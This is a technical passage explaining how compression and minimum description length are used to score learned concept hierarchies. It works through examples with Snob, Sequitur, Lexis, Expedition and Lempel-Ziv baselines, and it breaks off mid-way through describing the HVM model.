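# Compression as a test of learned concept hierarchies

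## Concept hierarchies, codes and description length

A concept hierarchy is a set of concepts in which some are parts or special cases of others. Biologists and librarians draw up such hierarchies by hand, but a computer program can also form one from raw observations without being told the right categories. *Models of Incremental Concept Formation* (Gennari, Langley and Fisher, 1989) describes a program that receives objects one at a time and has to group them, define each group and arrange the groups from general to specific. Since the program has no correct answers to compare with, the resulting concepts have to be judged in another way. One test is to rewrite the observations using the concepts, count the bits needed for the concepts and the rewritten observations together, and compare that total with the size of the original observations.

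The links in a hierarchy can mean two things. In an is-a hierarchy, the lower concept is a special case of the higher one. A penguin is a bird, and most of what holds for birds holds for penguins too. In a part-whole hierarchy, the lower concept is a component of the higher one. A wheel is part of a bicycle, but very little of what holds for bicycles holds for wheels. EPAM, an early program that modelled how people memorise words, stored the nonsense syllable GAK as a list of three letters, and each letter could itself be a list of lines. Both kinds of link can save bits. Is-a links let us state a shared property once, for the general concept, and part-whole links let us spell out a recurring combination once and then refer to it by a short name.

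Compression is one of several ways to test a learned concept hierarchy. An expert can read through the concepts and judge whether they make sense. If specialists have agreed on a hierarchy for the same field, called a reference ontology, one can measure how much of it the program has recovered. Category utility is the number of additional attributes of an object that one can expect to guess correctly from knowing its category, divided by the number of categories. One can also use the concepts for a task, such as filling in missing attributes of new objects, and score the result. Compression requires a code, but its main appeal is that it requires no expert, reference ontology or choice of task.

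### From probabilities to bits

A code is an agreed table that turns each possible item into a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. The description length of something is the number of bits it takes in that code. To send codewords one after another without separators, the sender needs a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For three symbols, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, but 0, 01 and 10 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

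This rule makes short codewords scarce. Whoever gives the codeword 0 to one symbol has used up half of all binary strings, because nothing else may now start with 0. A codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^−L, and the shares cannot add up to more than one:

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most one, so they can be treated as probabilities. Every code therefore implies a probability for each item, and every set of probabilities implies a code. An item of probability p gets −log2 p bits, so an item with a probability of one in two gets 1 bit, one in eight gets 3, and one in a thousand gets about 10. If items turn up with these probabilities, no other code is shorter on average. Fractions of a bit are allowed because the message is never sent and only its length matters.

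Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, gives the example of the string baeaecdaeeccbc, which has fourteen letters from an alphabet of five. A code that uses the same number of bits for every letter needs 3 bits per letter, or 42 in total. But a, c and e are more common in the string than b and d. A code that uses 2 bits for each of the common letters and 3 for each of the rare ones needs only 31 bits.

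### Why compression points to regularity

The saving came from the uneven use of letters, and compression in general depends on such regularities. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, which is enough to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

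Such savings are very unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance of saving over 20 bits on coin tosses is below one in a million. If a set of concepts shortens the data by thousands of bits, the concepts have caught some regularity in the data, but the saving does not show which one. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They stress that their measure does not show whether that structure matters for any particular task.

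The argument also requires the code to be fixed before the data arrive. Afterwards, anyone can design a code that assigns the observed sequence the codeword 1, and so "compress" pure noise to a single bit. Concepts learned from the data could produce the same spurious compression, so the total description length should include the bits needed to describe them.

### Two-part codes

In a two-part code the sender first states a model H, here the set of concepts, and then the data D in terms of that model. The total is

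L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H).

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is the advice to prefer the model with the smallest total.

The receiver cannot decode the 31 bits for Galbrun's string without knowing which letters have the short codewords. If the sender states the five letter counts at 4 bits each, that adds 20 bits, and the total of 51 is worse than the plain code's 42. For a string ten times as long with the same proportions, the counts need 8 bits each and the total is 40 + 310 = 350 bits, against 420 for the plain code. Both strings have the same regularity, but only in the longer one does the code save more bits than the counts add.

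A toy case with concepts works the same way. A sender has to describe 64 animals, half of them birds and half fish, with ten yes-or-no attributes each. A plain list takes 640 bits. The sender can instead state one typical profile for birds and one for fish (20 bits) and label every animal as one or the other (64 bits). If the only exceptions are three penguins, which match the bird profile except that they do not fly, each needs a correction of 10 bits, 6 to pick out the animal and 4 to pick out the attribute. The three corrections take 30 bits, and saying how many there are takes another 6, so the total is 120 bits.

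Should "penguin" be a concept of its own? A third profile costs 10 bits, and each of the 32 birds, penguins included, now needs a second bit on its label. That makes 42 bits spent to save 30, so the answer is no. With five penguins it would be yes. The price drops if the hierarchy itself does some work: if the sender describes a penguin as a bird with one attribute changed, the profile costs 4 bits where it had cost 10, the total price is 36, and four penguins are enough. (This leaves out the bit or two that announce the extra class.)

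Classification of this kind is where the criterion started. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, complained that the similarity measures of their day produced significantly different groupings of the same things, and that users simply picked whichever they found most useful. They proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the briefest record of all the measurements. Their message has five components:

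1. the number of classes
2. a dictionary of class names
3. a description of each class
4. the class of each thing
5. the attributes of each thing, in the code for its class

In its first tests, their program, Snob, agreed well with conventional taxonomy. Wallace and Dowe's *Intrinsic classification by MML* later presented such classification as a form of concept formation. It also stated the rule behind the penguin arithmetic, which is to accept a new class exactly when it saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

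Wallace's school calls the principle minimum message length and derives it from Bayes's theorem. The most probable hypothesis given the data maximises Pr(H) × Pr(D|H), and the −log2 of that product is the length of a two-part message. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, developed a closely related principle for time series, mostly independently, and gave MDL its name. The two differ more in philosophy than in practice. Rissanen rejected the assumption that a true distribution generates the data, and treated a model as a language for describing regularities.

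One objection to both is that the world is complicated, so a preference for short descriptions must mislead. Grünwald answers that MDL is a strategy for limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. If the real relation between two quantities is an exponential curve and the candidate models are polynomials, MDL picks a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and higher degrees as points accumulate, getting closer to the curve. This answer seems right. It implies that when a concept doesn't shorten the description enough to justify the bits needed to encode it, that result applies only to the data at hand and may change with data on more penguins.

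### Lossless and lossy codes

All the codes so far are lossless, meaning that the receiver recovers the data exactly. In a lossy code, the receiver gets only an approximation. The animal example becomes lossy if the sender drops the corrections. The total then falls from 120 bits to 84, but the receiver's data wrongly lists three penguins as able to fly.

Lossy compression works well for photographs and music, but it makes comparisons between concepts unreliable. As Galbrun points out, a description may be shorter because it captures the structure better or because it reconstructs the data less accurately, and its length doesn't show which. The usual solution is to count the corrections as part of the description, as above. Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem because they reconstruct a neural network's internal activity only approximately.

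### Prequential codes

A sender can also encode data without stating a model. In a prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code, sender and receiver start from the same initial guess. The sender encodes the first item in −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the guess gives that item. Both sides then update the guess in the same way before the next item. The receiver can decode each item because its prediction depends only on items already received.

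Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give a simple updating rule that, after m tosses with m₁ ones, assigns probability (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1) to another one. For the eight tosses 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, the first prediction is ½, so the first toss takes 1 bit. The next three take 0.42, 0.26 and 0.19 bits as the predicted probability of a one rises. The zero, which the rule gives a probability of only 0.1, takes 3.32 bits, and the last three tosses take 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. The total is about 6.3 bits, against 8 for a plain listing. A two-part code uses about 7.5 bits, with 3.2 for the number of ones and 4.3 for the tosses given that number.

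Learning also adds to the length of a prequential message, because poor early predictions take more bits to correct. This suits neural networks, whose millions of parameters would take far too many bits to list. In the procedure Finzi and colleagues describe, the sender encodes each piece of training data with the current network and then trains the network on that piece, while the receiver trains an identical copy. The drawback is that no part of the message corresponds to a list of concepts. Galbrun gives this as the reason most work on finding patterns in data still uses two-part codes, where one can see what made the message shorter.

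### The shortest possible description

The compressed length of a string always depends on the chosen code. Kolmogorov complexity is the closest thing to the length of its shortest description in any code. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose programming language, that prints x and stops.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one did. A second program could then run through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. It would need only the first program, a loop and the number one million, say 50,000 bits in total. (If the first program is longer than that, a larger number can replace the million.) But then a 50,000-bit program would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

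We can still bound K from above, since any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) gives figures that show how loose such a bound can be. The common compressor gzip, which is based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes. The best entry in a public contest, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97 megabytes, including the size of the program. More than two thirds of gzip's output size was therefore due to regularity that gzip had missed. So a failure to compress data never shows that the data have no further structure.

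The definition of K mentions a programming language, and the choice matters less than one might fear, at least for long strings. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B. Someone can write an interpreter for A in B, and it has some fixed length. Put it in front of any program in A and the result is a program in B with the same output. The same works in the other direction, so for every string x

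|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages and not on x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s.

The constant c can still be large. If c is 10,000 bits, it is negligible in a comparison over a gigabyte of text, which is eight billion bits, but it is more than eighty times the length of the entire description of the 64 animals. On small data, two people using different languages can rank the same two sets of concepts in opposite orders, and the theorem does not determine which of them is right.

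Results depend even more on the choice of code with the restricted codes that people use in practice, because their designers decide how many bits each kind of concept takes. With four penguins, adding the concept "penguin" shortened the total description when its profile took 4 bits, but not when it took 10. Galbrun notes that hand-made codes for the model invite the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale". Rissanen's later work addresses this problem for many standard statistical models by coding the data with a whole family of models at once and choosing the code with the best worst case. There is usually no such method for concept hierarchies, so a difference of a few bits between two hierarchies means little. A difference of thousands of bits is more meaningful if it remains under a different code.

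## How a learned hierarchy is scored in bits

To describe data through a concept hierarchy, a sender needs bits for four things:

1. definitions, which spell out each concept in basic symbols or in terms of concepts already defined
2. pointers, the codewords that stand for a concept wherever it occurs in the data
3. fillers, for concepts that contain a variable (an abstract slot that any of several chunks can fill), since each use has to specify which chunk fills the slot
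4. exceptions, which correct the places where the data differ from the concept

The length of a pointer usually depends on how often the concept occurs. In the dictionary codes that Galbrun surveys, a concept's share of all uses serves as its probability. The dictionary must also keep the single letters so that the sender can encode stretches of data that no larger concept covers.

### When a shared part pays for itself

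Suppose the letters a, b, c and d take 2 bits each. There are two words, abcdbbca and abcddacb, and the message consists of word 1, word 2, word 2 and word 1. Spelled out in full, the message has 32 letters and takes 64 bits.

A flat dictionary lists each word once, which takes 2 × 16 = 32 bits. Each of the four words in the message then needs only a 1-bit pointer, for a total of 36 bits. This is a large saving for such a short message. LZ78, a general-purpose compressor, makes the same message longer.

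Both words begin with abcd, so the sender can also store abcd as a concept and use it to define the words. Spelling out abcd takes 8 bits. Each word is now five symbols long, abcd followed by four letters. There are five possible symbols, so each symbol takes log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The dictionary takes 8 + 10 × 2.32 = 31.2 bits, and the same four pointers bring the total to 35.2 bits, which is 0.8 bits less than without the extra level of hierarchy.

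The saving is small because adding a concept also lengthens the codes for the other symbols. In each word, one pointer of 2.32 bits replaces four letters that took 8 bits, which saves 5.68 bits. But the other four letters now take 2.32 bits each instead of 2, which adds 1.29 bits. The net saving is 4.39 bits per word. Two words therefore save 8.78 bits, slightly more than the 8 bits needed to define abcd, and a third word built on abcd would increase the gain.

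These figures do not include the bits that tell the receiver where each dictionary entry ends. A 3-bit length marker is enough for entries of up to eight symbols. The hierarchical dictionary has one more entry than the flat one, so it needs one more marker.

| Bits for the dictionary | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32 | 48 |
| With abcd as a concept | 31.2 | 42.8 |
| Flat, with length markers | 38 | 57 |
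| With abcd, with length markers | 40.2 | 54.8 |

With markers, the two-word hierarchy is 2.2 bits worse than the flat dictionary, while the three-word hierarchy is 2.2 bits better. If the markers instead use the Elias gamma code, which gives small numbers shorter codewords than large ones, the two-word dictionaries take 46 and 46.2 bits. So with two words, whether abcd is worth storing as a concept depends on how the code writes lengths. That choice would not matter with ten words, because the saving grows by more than 4 bits with every word that reuses abcd.

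The same message can also be encoded with a variable. Every word in it is abcd followed by either bbca or dacb, so the sender can define one template, abcd plus a slot, and two chunks that fit the slot. The template has five symbols and takes 11.6 bits, and the two chunks take 8 bits each. Because there is only one template, the message needs no pointers to it, only 1 bit per word to pick the chunk that fills the slot. The total is 31.6 bits, fewer than with either dictionary. Picking from more chunks would take more bits. With eight chunks, each use of the template would take 3 bits.

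Now suppose the last word is abcdbbcc, with one letter changed. A correction takes 7 bits, 5 to pick out one of the 32 positions and 2 to give the letter. Adding the variant as a third word built on abcd would take 11.6 bits and would also lengthen some of the pointers. The correction takes fewer bits for a single error, but as with the penguins, adding a new word would save bits if the variant recurred often enough.

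### Is-a hierarchies: paying for classes

In an is-a hierarchy, the definitions are descriptions of classes and the pointers are class labels. Snob, the classification program that Wallace and Boulton introduced, describes a class by numbers, such as the average and spread of wing length in a class of birds, or the share of those birds that can fly. The sender has to decide how precisely to state these numbers, because extra digits make the code for the members more accurate but lengthen the definition.

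Wallace and Dowe set the precision of each number in a class description to roughly the expected error in estimating it from the data. A large class allows better estimates, so its numbers get more digits. For a yes-or-no attribute, their formula for the message length contains the term ½ log2(N/12 + 1), where N is the number of members. That is about 0.9 bits for a class of 32 and 3.2 bits for a class of 1,000. The description therefore grows slowly with class size, while the saving grows in proportion to the number of members, so a large class is more likely than a small one to save more bits than its description uses.

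Snob also checks each attribute of each class separately. If a special description of wing length for birds saves no more bits than it takes to state, the program uses the figures for the whole population instead. This is a simple form of inheritance, in which the description of a class includes only the ways it differs from the whole population.

How a code assigns items to classes can affect both the message length and which classes are found. Suppose an animal fits two overlapping classes equally well, and the combined probability of the class and the animal is 0.04 for each. If the sender has to name one class, the animal takes −log2 0.04 = 4.6 bits. But the choice between the classes carries no information about the animal, so a code that assigns the animal partly to each class saves that bit and takes −log2 0.08 = 3.6 bits. Wallace and Dowe note that when each item must be assigned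 wholly to one class, two distinct bell-shaped classes whose averages are less than 2.5 standard deviations apart get merged into one, however much data there is. Partial assignment removes this error.

This version of Snob produces a flat list of classes, although Boulton and Wallace had published a measure for hierarchical classification in 1973. *The Cruncher* (Pickett and Oates, 2005) describes a program of the same name that forms an ontology, here a network of general and specific concepts. The program takes attribute-value data, a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute, such as number of legs. The program needs no labels and uses description length to decide which concepts to form.

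Pickett and Oates compare their method with two older ways of organising such tables. A concept lattice has a node for every combination of attributes that some group of objects shares, so it can easily have more nodes than the table has rows. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly joins the most similar objects or groups until one group remains, but by itself it does not identify which of the intermediate groups are real categories. Counting bits provides a way to choose them, since most of the possible nodes would take more bits to state than they save.

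The Cruncher formed categories from a table of animals and their traits, and Pickett and Oates call these categories "nearly zoologically accurate". They judged this by comparing the categories with zoology, not by the number of bits saved. The accuracy also depends on which traits the table includes, because a program given only legs, fins and feathers can recover a zoological group only if its members share such traits.

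They also used the program in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and to learn models from sensor readings without being told what the readings meant. In reinforcement learning, the concepts were macro-actions, stored pieces of behaviour that the system can select as if they were single actions. If good solutions to several tasks share a piece of behaviour, storing it once shortens their joint description and gives the system something to try on the next task. *Towards Relational Theory Formation from Undifferentiated Sensor Data* (Pickett, 2011) extends this work with a later system, Ontol, which builds an ontology from unlabelled data. A second algorithm then uses that ontology to learn a new category from a handful of positive examples.

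### Part-whole hierarchies: what different systems count

The dictionary with abcd in it is a small part-whole hierarchy. De Marcken (1996), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, learned such hierarchies from text without spaces and from recorded speech. His central idea was to represent the lexicon and the text in the same way. A sentence is a sequence of words from the lexicon, and so is each word, down to single characters. The program learned "National Football League" from a large body of text as one entry made up of smaller entries. In a code of this kind, defining an entry takes as many bits as the pointers to its parts, so a pointer has the same code length in both halves of the two-part message.

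De Marcken's algorithm starts from a simple lexicon and repeats two steps. First it keeps the entries fixed and adjusts their probabilities, which determine the codeword lengths. Then it changes the set of entries in ways it predicts will improve the fit.

Earlier programs of this sort often got stuck with a poor lexicon that no small change could improve. De Marcken avoided much of this problem by storing each entry as a plain string of characters and working out its parts afresh. Early on, the shortest encoding of "watermelon" may be wa + term + el + on. Once "water" and "melon" are in the lexicon, the next analysis of the string replaces this with water + melon in one step. A program that stored the four-part version as a fixed structure would have to change it piece by piece, and the intermediate versions might well be longer than the original.

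The method equalled or beat almost all other compressors in de Marcken's tests, which included the Brown corpus of American English and the Calgary corpus, a standard set of files for comparing compressors. Its units also agreed well with the words that people recognise. However, a bit count does not show why a pattern occurs. Children hear "eat your peas" and "clean your plate" far more often than "eat your plate" because of what happens at dinner, not because of English grammar. Storing "eatyourpeas" as a word can still save bits. De Marcken's representation reduces this problem by building the spurious entry from "eat", "your" and "peas", which remain available as words.

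Other systems find a hierarchy without counting bits at all. Sequitur, which Nevill-Manning (1996) presents in *Inferring Sequential Structure*, reads a sequence symbol by symbol and maintains a set of rewriting rules under two constraints. No pair of neighbouring symbols may occur twice, and every rule must have at least two uses. On the two words from the example, written as one string, it proceeds as follows:

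1. After abcdbbc, the pair bc has occurred twice. Sequitur creates the rule A → bc and shortens the string to aAdbA.
2. After four more letters, aabc, the pair aA has occurred twice. The rule B → aA turns the string into BdbAaB.
3. The next letter, d, repeats the pair Bd, so Sequitur creates C → Bd. Rule B now occurs only inside C, and Sequitur removes it by writing C → aAd.
4. The last four letters, dacb, repeat no pair. The result is CbAaCdacb, with A → bc and C → aAd.

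Rule C is abcd, the shared part. But Sequitur has also kept a rule for bc, a more doubtful concept. The two uses of bc took four symbols before the rule and still take four after it, two for the pointers and two for the definition. The second constraint guarantees that every rule is reused, but not that the reuse shortens anything.

To compress a file with Sequitur, Nevill-Manning has to add a separate code for the grammar, and he compares several. In one, the sender transmits a rule's contents as part of the text the first time the rule would apply. The second time, the sender points back to that part of the text, and the receiver can construct the rule from it, so the sender never lists the rules. The length of the compressed file depends on the code for the grammar as well as on the hierarchy. He uses minimum description length at another stage, to justify generalising from the observed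 sequence to a model with branches and loops.

Siyari, Dilkina and Dovrolis (2016), in *Lexis*, represent a hierarchy as a network whose edges (arrows) lead from letters to intermediate strings and from these to the target strings. Every intermediate string must be used at least twice. Instead of bits, they minimise either the number of edges or the number of concatenations, which are the joins needed to assemble all the strings.

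Their greedy algorithm adds one intermediate string at a time. Suppose a string of length L occurs R times without overlapping. Without its own node it takes RL edges. With one, it takes L edges to build it and R to use it, so the saving is

RL − (L + R) = (R − 1)(L − 1) − 1.

Reusing a string of length L that occurs R times saves (R − 1)(L − 1) concatenations. The algorithm picks the string with the largest saving and repeats until no string of two or more symbols recurs. For the two words, it first picks abcd, which saves 3 concatenations, and then bc, which saves 1.

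| Cost of the two words | Flat | With abcd | With abcd and bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenations | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Edges | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Bits (without length markers) | 32 | 31.2 | 34.2 |

Adding bc reduces the number of concatenations, leaves the number of edges unchanged and increases the number of bits. The bits increase because every pointer in the two words now has to select one of six symbols, whereas an edge counts as 1 however many nodes there are to choose from. Siyari and colleagues deliberately did not penalise the number of nodes separately, because minimising edges or concatenations tends to keep it low anyway. This is clearly the right choice for one of their applications, assembling long DNA molecules from shorter ones, where the laboratory has to perform every join and so needs to minimise the number of joins. As tests of learned concepts, however, both counts rate small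 concepts with little reuse too favourably.

### A gain over predicting single characters

*Expedition* (Madani, 2021) scores concepts by how well a system can predict them. The program, also called Expedition, reads lines of text with the spaces removed and starts with single characters as its only concepts. It splits each line into existing concepts, learns which ones tend to occur near each other, and periodically joins frequent neighbours into larger concepts. After enough training, it adds a new layer, in which each concept is either a copy of one from the layer below or a combination of two.

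The score of a concept c made up of the characters c₁, c₂ and so on is

log [ P(c) / (P(c₁) × P(c₂) × …) ],

where P(c) is the probability that Expedition gives to the concept from the surrounding concepts, up to three on each side. The denominator is the baseline. It belongs to an imaginary predictor that knows how common each character is in the text, ignores all context and treats characters as independent. If t, h and e each made up one sixteenth of the text, this baseline would need 12 bits for "the". If Expedition predicts "the" with a probability of 1/32, it needs 5 bits, so the score is 7.

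Larger concepts can score higher because, although a longer string is generally harder to predict, the baseline also needs more bits for it. Adding a character to a concept improves the score when it lowers the concept's probability by a smaller factor than it lowers the baseline's probability for the whole string. Madani considered comparing each layer with the one below it instead. He kept the comparison with single characters because they are the input, whereas the system produces the higher layers.

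The score resembles a compression gain but differs from one in three ways. One is that Madani does not count the bits needed to define the dictionary. After nearly two million lines, one of his models had about 12,000 new concepts in its top layer that it had used more than 50 times each. Each concept is a pair drawn from a layer of around 3,000, so defining one would take roughly 23 bits, and defining all of them would take under 300,000. Spread over some 110 million characters, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per character. The omission hardly matters with so much text, though it would matter a great deal with a few pages.

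The use of context on both sides is a more serious problem, because a receiver decodes a line from left to right and cannot use concepts that have not arrived yet. If two concepts occur only next to each other, each predicts the other with certainty. Expedition would assign 0 bits to both, but a real message would still need bits to indicate that the pair occurs. Adding up the scores of the concepts in a line therefore does not give the number of bits a sender could save.

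Madani also averages the score over the concepts in a line. Suppose one way of splitting a line gives ten concepts that save 3 bits each, and another gives four that save 6 each. The first saves 30 bits and the second 24, but the averages are 3 and 6, so the second scores higher in Expedition. Madani wanted an objective that encourages the system to build larger concepts, and the average does this even when another split would save more bits in total.

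A high score is also easier to get against this baseline than against a serious compressor, because the baseline doesn't account for patterns such as u usually following q. On abstracts of research grants, Expedition learned many words and parts of phrases. But the most frequent new concept in the same model's top layer was "sand", which it used about 54,000 times, although the word occurs only hundreds of times in the text. Madani attributes this to the system joining the final s of plural nouns to the "and" that followed.

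### The search for the best dictionary

Each of these scores is for a dictionary that a program found, and a better dictionary may exist. The 32-letter example message contains up to 528 substrings, and any set of them could serve as a dictionary. Even with a fixed dictionary, the program must choose how to split the data. In Madani's example, a program splits "anewbike" wrongly if it commits to "an" first, because it then has to split "ewbike".

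Faster computers alone would not solve this problem. Siyari and colleagues proved that finding the lowest-cost hierarchy is NP-hard under both of their cost functions. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Even the best single concept is hard to find. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about which pieces of a solution people choose to keep, proves this for helpers, pieces of program stored for reuse. It scores a set of helpers by its compression utility, the sum of each helper's size times the number of programs that contain it, and subtracts nothing for storage. By this measure, abcd would score 4 × 2 = 8 on the two words. The whole of word 1 would also score 8 × 1 = 8, although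 storing a word for a single use saves nothing. The paper's model of learning from past tasks uses a fixed number of helpers per task instead of a penalty for storage.

The proof uses the simplest possible version of the problem, in which every program is a row of n symbols. A helper selects some of the positions, and a program matches if its symbols there are the same as those in a given reference row. The helper's score is the number of selected positions times the number of matching programs. In one example, the reference row is A, A, X and there are three programs. Selecting the first two positions matches two programs and scores 4, while selecting only the first matches all three and scores 3. Selecting more positions can reduce the number of matching programs, so the difficulty is finding the selection with the highest score.

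The proof shows that this problem contains another one that is already known to be hard. Imagine a table that records which people speak which languages. The task is to find a group of people and a set of languages such that everyone in the group speaks all the languages, and the number of people times the number of languages is as large as possible. Mathematicians call this the maximum-edge biclique problem, and Peeters proved in 2003 that the question of whether a given product can be reached is NP-complete. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check.)

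The translation treats each person as a program and each language as a position in it. The position holds the reference symbol if the person speaks that language, and otherwise a symbol that occurs nowhere else. A helper that selects some languages then matches exactly the people who speak all of them, and its score is the product to be maximised. (The full proof makes several copies of each person, which multiplies all such scores by the same number.) A fast method for finding the best helper would therefore solve the language problem too. The problem is harder still for real programs, because they are trees rather than rows, and a helper may contain variables and fit in many places.

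These results concern the worst case, and a simple search may do well on ordinary data. But different searches can give different results. Siyari and colleagues ran two of them on 2,309 strings from research abstracts, containing 245,968 symbols. Their greedy algorithm produced 169,060 edges. A faster method that always picks the longest repeated string produced 183,961, almost 9% more. Both were scored the same way on the same data, so the whole difference came from the search.

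The best total a program finds is only an upper limit on the lowest total its kind of concept could achieve, so a system that scores worse than another may have worse concepts or just a worse search. One precaution is to repeat the search from different starting points. For Snob, Wallace and Dowe recommend starting from random classifications into five to nine classes. If the totals from different starts vary by 500 bits, a 200-bit lead over a rival hierarchy is no evidence of better concepts.

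## Lempel-Ziv as the baseline to beat

The total for a learned hierarchy is informative only when compared with the total for another method. The usual baseline is a Lempel-Ziv compressor, one of a family that began with two papers by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, in 1977 (LZ77) and 1978 (LZ78). These compressors replace repeated strings with pointers, run on any sequence, need no tuning and come with a mathematical guarantee. LZ78 also builds a dictionary, so it seems a natural comparison for a program that learns chunks.

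### How LZ78 and LZ77 work

LZ78 cuts a sequence into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase:

1. Start with a dictionary that contains only the empty string.
2. Read letters for as long as they form a string that is already in the dictionary.
3. When the next letter makes the string new, send a pointer to the part already in the dictionary, followed by the new letter.
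4. Add the new string to the dictionary and continue from the next letter.

The receiver makes the same additions after each phrase, so the sender never transmits the dictionary. On the 32-letter message from the two-word example (abcdbbca, abcddacb, abcddacb, abcdbbca), these steps give 17 phrases:

a, b, c, d, bb, ca, ab, cd, da, cb, abc, dd, ac, ba, bc, db, bca

Phrase 11, abc, is phrase 7 (ab) plus a new letter, c. When phrase k is encoded, the dictionary has k entries, counting the empty string, so a pointer takes log2 k bits, rounded up. The new letter takes 2 bits. The pointers take 54 bits and the new letters 34, for a total of 88 bits, compared with 64 for the uncompressed string.

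The dictionary of whole words took 36 bits, 52 fewer than LZ78 but only 28 fewer than the plain letters. Almost half of the margin over LZ78 is there because LZ78 made the message longer. The repeated words barely affect LZ78's total. A string of 32 letters from this alphabet can have at most 18 phrases (the four letters and 14 pairs), and 18 phrases would take 95 bits, only 7 more than LZ78 used here.

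LZ77 looks for the longest match between the upcoming text and a window of recent text, then sends the distance back to the match and its length. It has no explicit dictionary, but it can copy a whole word the second time the word occurs. Suppose a simple version uses 3 bits for a letter (1 to mark it as a letter and 2 to identify it) and 10 bits for a copy (1 to mark it as a copy, 5 for the distance and 4 for the length). It sends the first word and the letters dacb as 12 single letters and everything else as three copies, using 66 bits in total. The common program gzip combines LZ77 with a Huffman code, which gives frequent symbols shorter codewords. Its window usually covers only the last 32 kilobytes, as Hurwitz and colleagues point out, so it cannot use repetitions that are further apart. The older Unix program compress uses a variant of LZ78.

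### A guarantee for very long data

LZ78 does much better in the long run. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (Merhav, 2024) explains why the number of phrases, c, measures how repetitive a sequence is. In a repetitive sequence the phrases get longer quickly, so there are few of them. Each phrase needs a pointer of about log2 c bits, so the whole message takes roughly c log2 c bits.

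Ziv and Lempel compared LZ78 with finite-state encoders, which read one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. In the limit of long sequences, no such encoder achieves a better compression ratio than LZ78, even one designed for that particular sequence. A related result covers stationary and ergodic random sources, roughly those whose statistics do not change over time and can be learned from one long sample. On data from such a source, LZ78's bits per symbol approach the entropy rate, the lowest average that any lossless code can reach.

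Suppose a source keeps sending the two words and picks each one by tossing a coin. The word dictionary needs 1 bit per word, or one eighth of a bit per letter, and no code can do better on average. LZ78 approaches the same rate as the data grows, so the dictionary's lead per letter shrinks to zero even though its two words are exactly right. On data like these, a lead over LZ78 therefore only measures how much sooner the concepts reach that rate.

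LZ78 can need a lot of input before its output is shorter than the original. If the sender repeats the 32-letter message, LZ78's output is still longer than the plain letters after six copies. After seven copies it is shorter, at about 440 bits against 448. The word dictionary takes 60 bits for all seven copies.

*Scaling behaviour of entropy estimates* states that, for sources whose symbols are independent, the average excess of LZ78 over the entropy is proportional to 1/log N, where N is the length of the data. It also cites a proof by Shields that no such rate holds for stationary and ergodic sources in general. At a rate of 1/log N, halving the excess requires squaring the amount of data. If LZ78 used one bit per character too many on a thousand characters, it would still use half a bit too many on a million. According to *Quantifying hidden order out of equilibrium* (2017), how best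 to correct for this excess by extrapolating from short data is an open question.

LZ78 cannot exploit some regularities, however long the data is. Merhav gives the example of a sequence that lists all binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A program of a few lines can print it, but neither LZ78 nor any finite-state encoder can compress it. So a lead over LZ78 that persists on very long data suggests that the concepts express a rule that copying earlier strings cannot capture. A lead on a page of text is much weaker evidence of this.

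On short data, the Lempel-Ziv baseline depends on which variant is used. *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (Sagan and Weissman, 2024) turns LZ78's phrases into predictions. Its models estimate the probability of the next symbol from the symbols that previously followed the same beginning of a phrase, and they differ in how they treat symbols that have not yet followed it. Under a mild condition on the starting guess, all of them approach LZ78's bits per symbol on long sequences, but they can differ on short ones.

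One code in the family in effect treats every possible next phrase as equally likely. After the phrases a, b and c, the next phrase must be either d or one of those three followed by any of the four letters. That makes 13 possibilities, so encoding the phrase takes 3.7 bits, compared with 4 in ordinary LZ78. The whole 32-letter message takes 77 bits instead of 88, with the same phrases. A ten-bit advantage over LZ78 could therefore disappear if the baseline were another code with the same guarantee.

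### Chunks and variables against LZ78

In *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, Wu, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) compare LZ78 with their hierarchical variable model (HVM), a program that learns a concept hierarchy from sequences. HVM extends the earlier hierarchical chunking model (HCM), which Wu, Éltető and colleagues presented in *Learning Structure from the Ground up*, by learning variables as well as chunks.

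HVM starts with single symbols and repeats the following steps:

1. Go through the sequence from left to right, each time taking the longest known chunk that fits.
2. Count how often each chunk occurs and how often it follows each other chunk.
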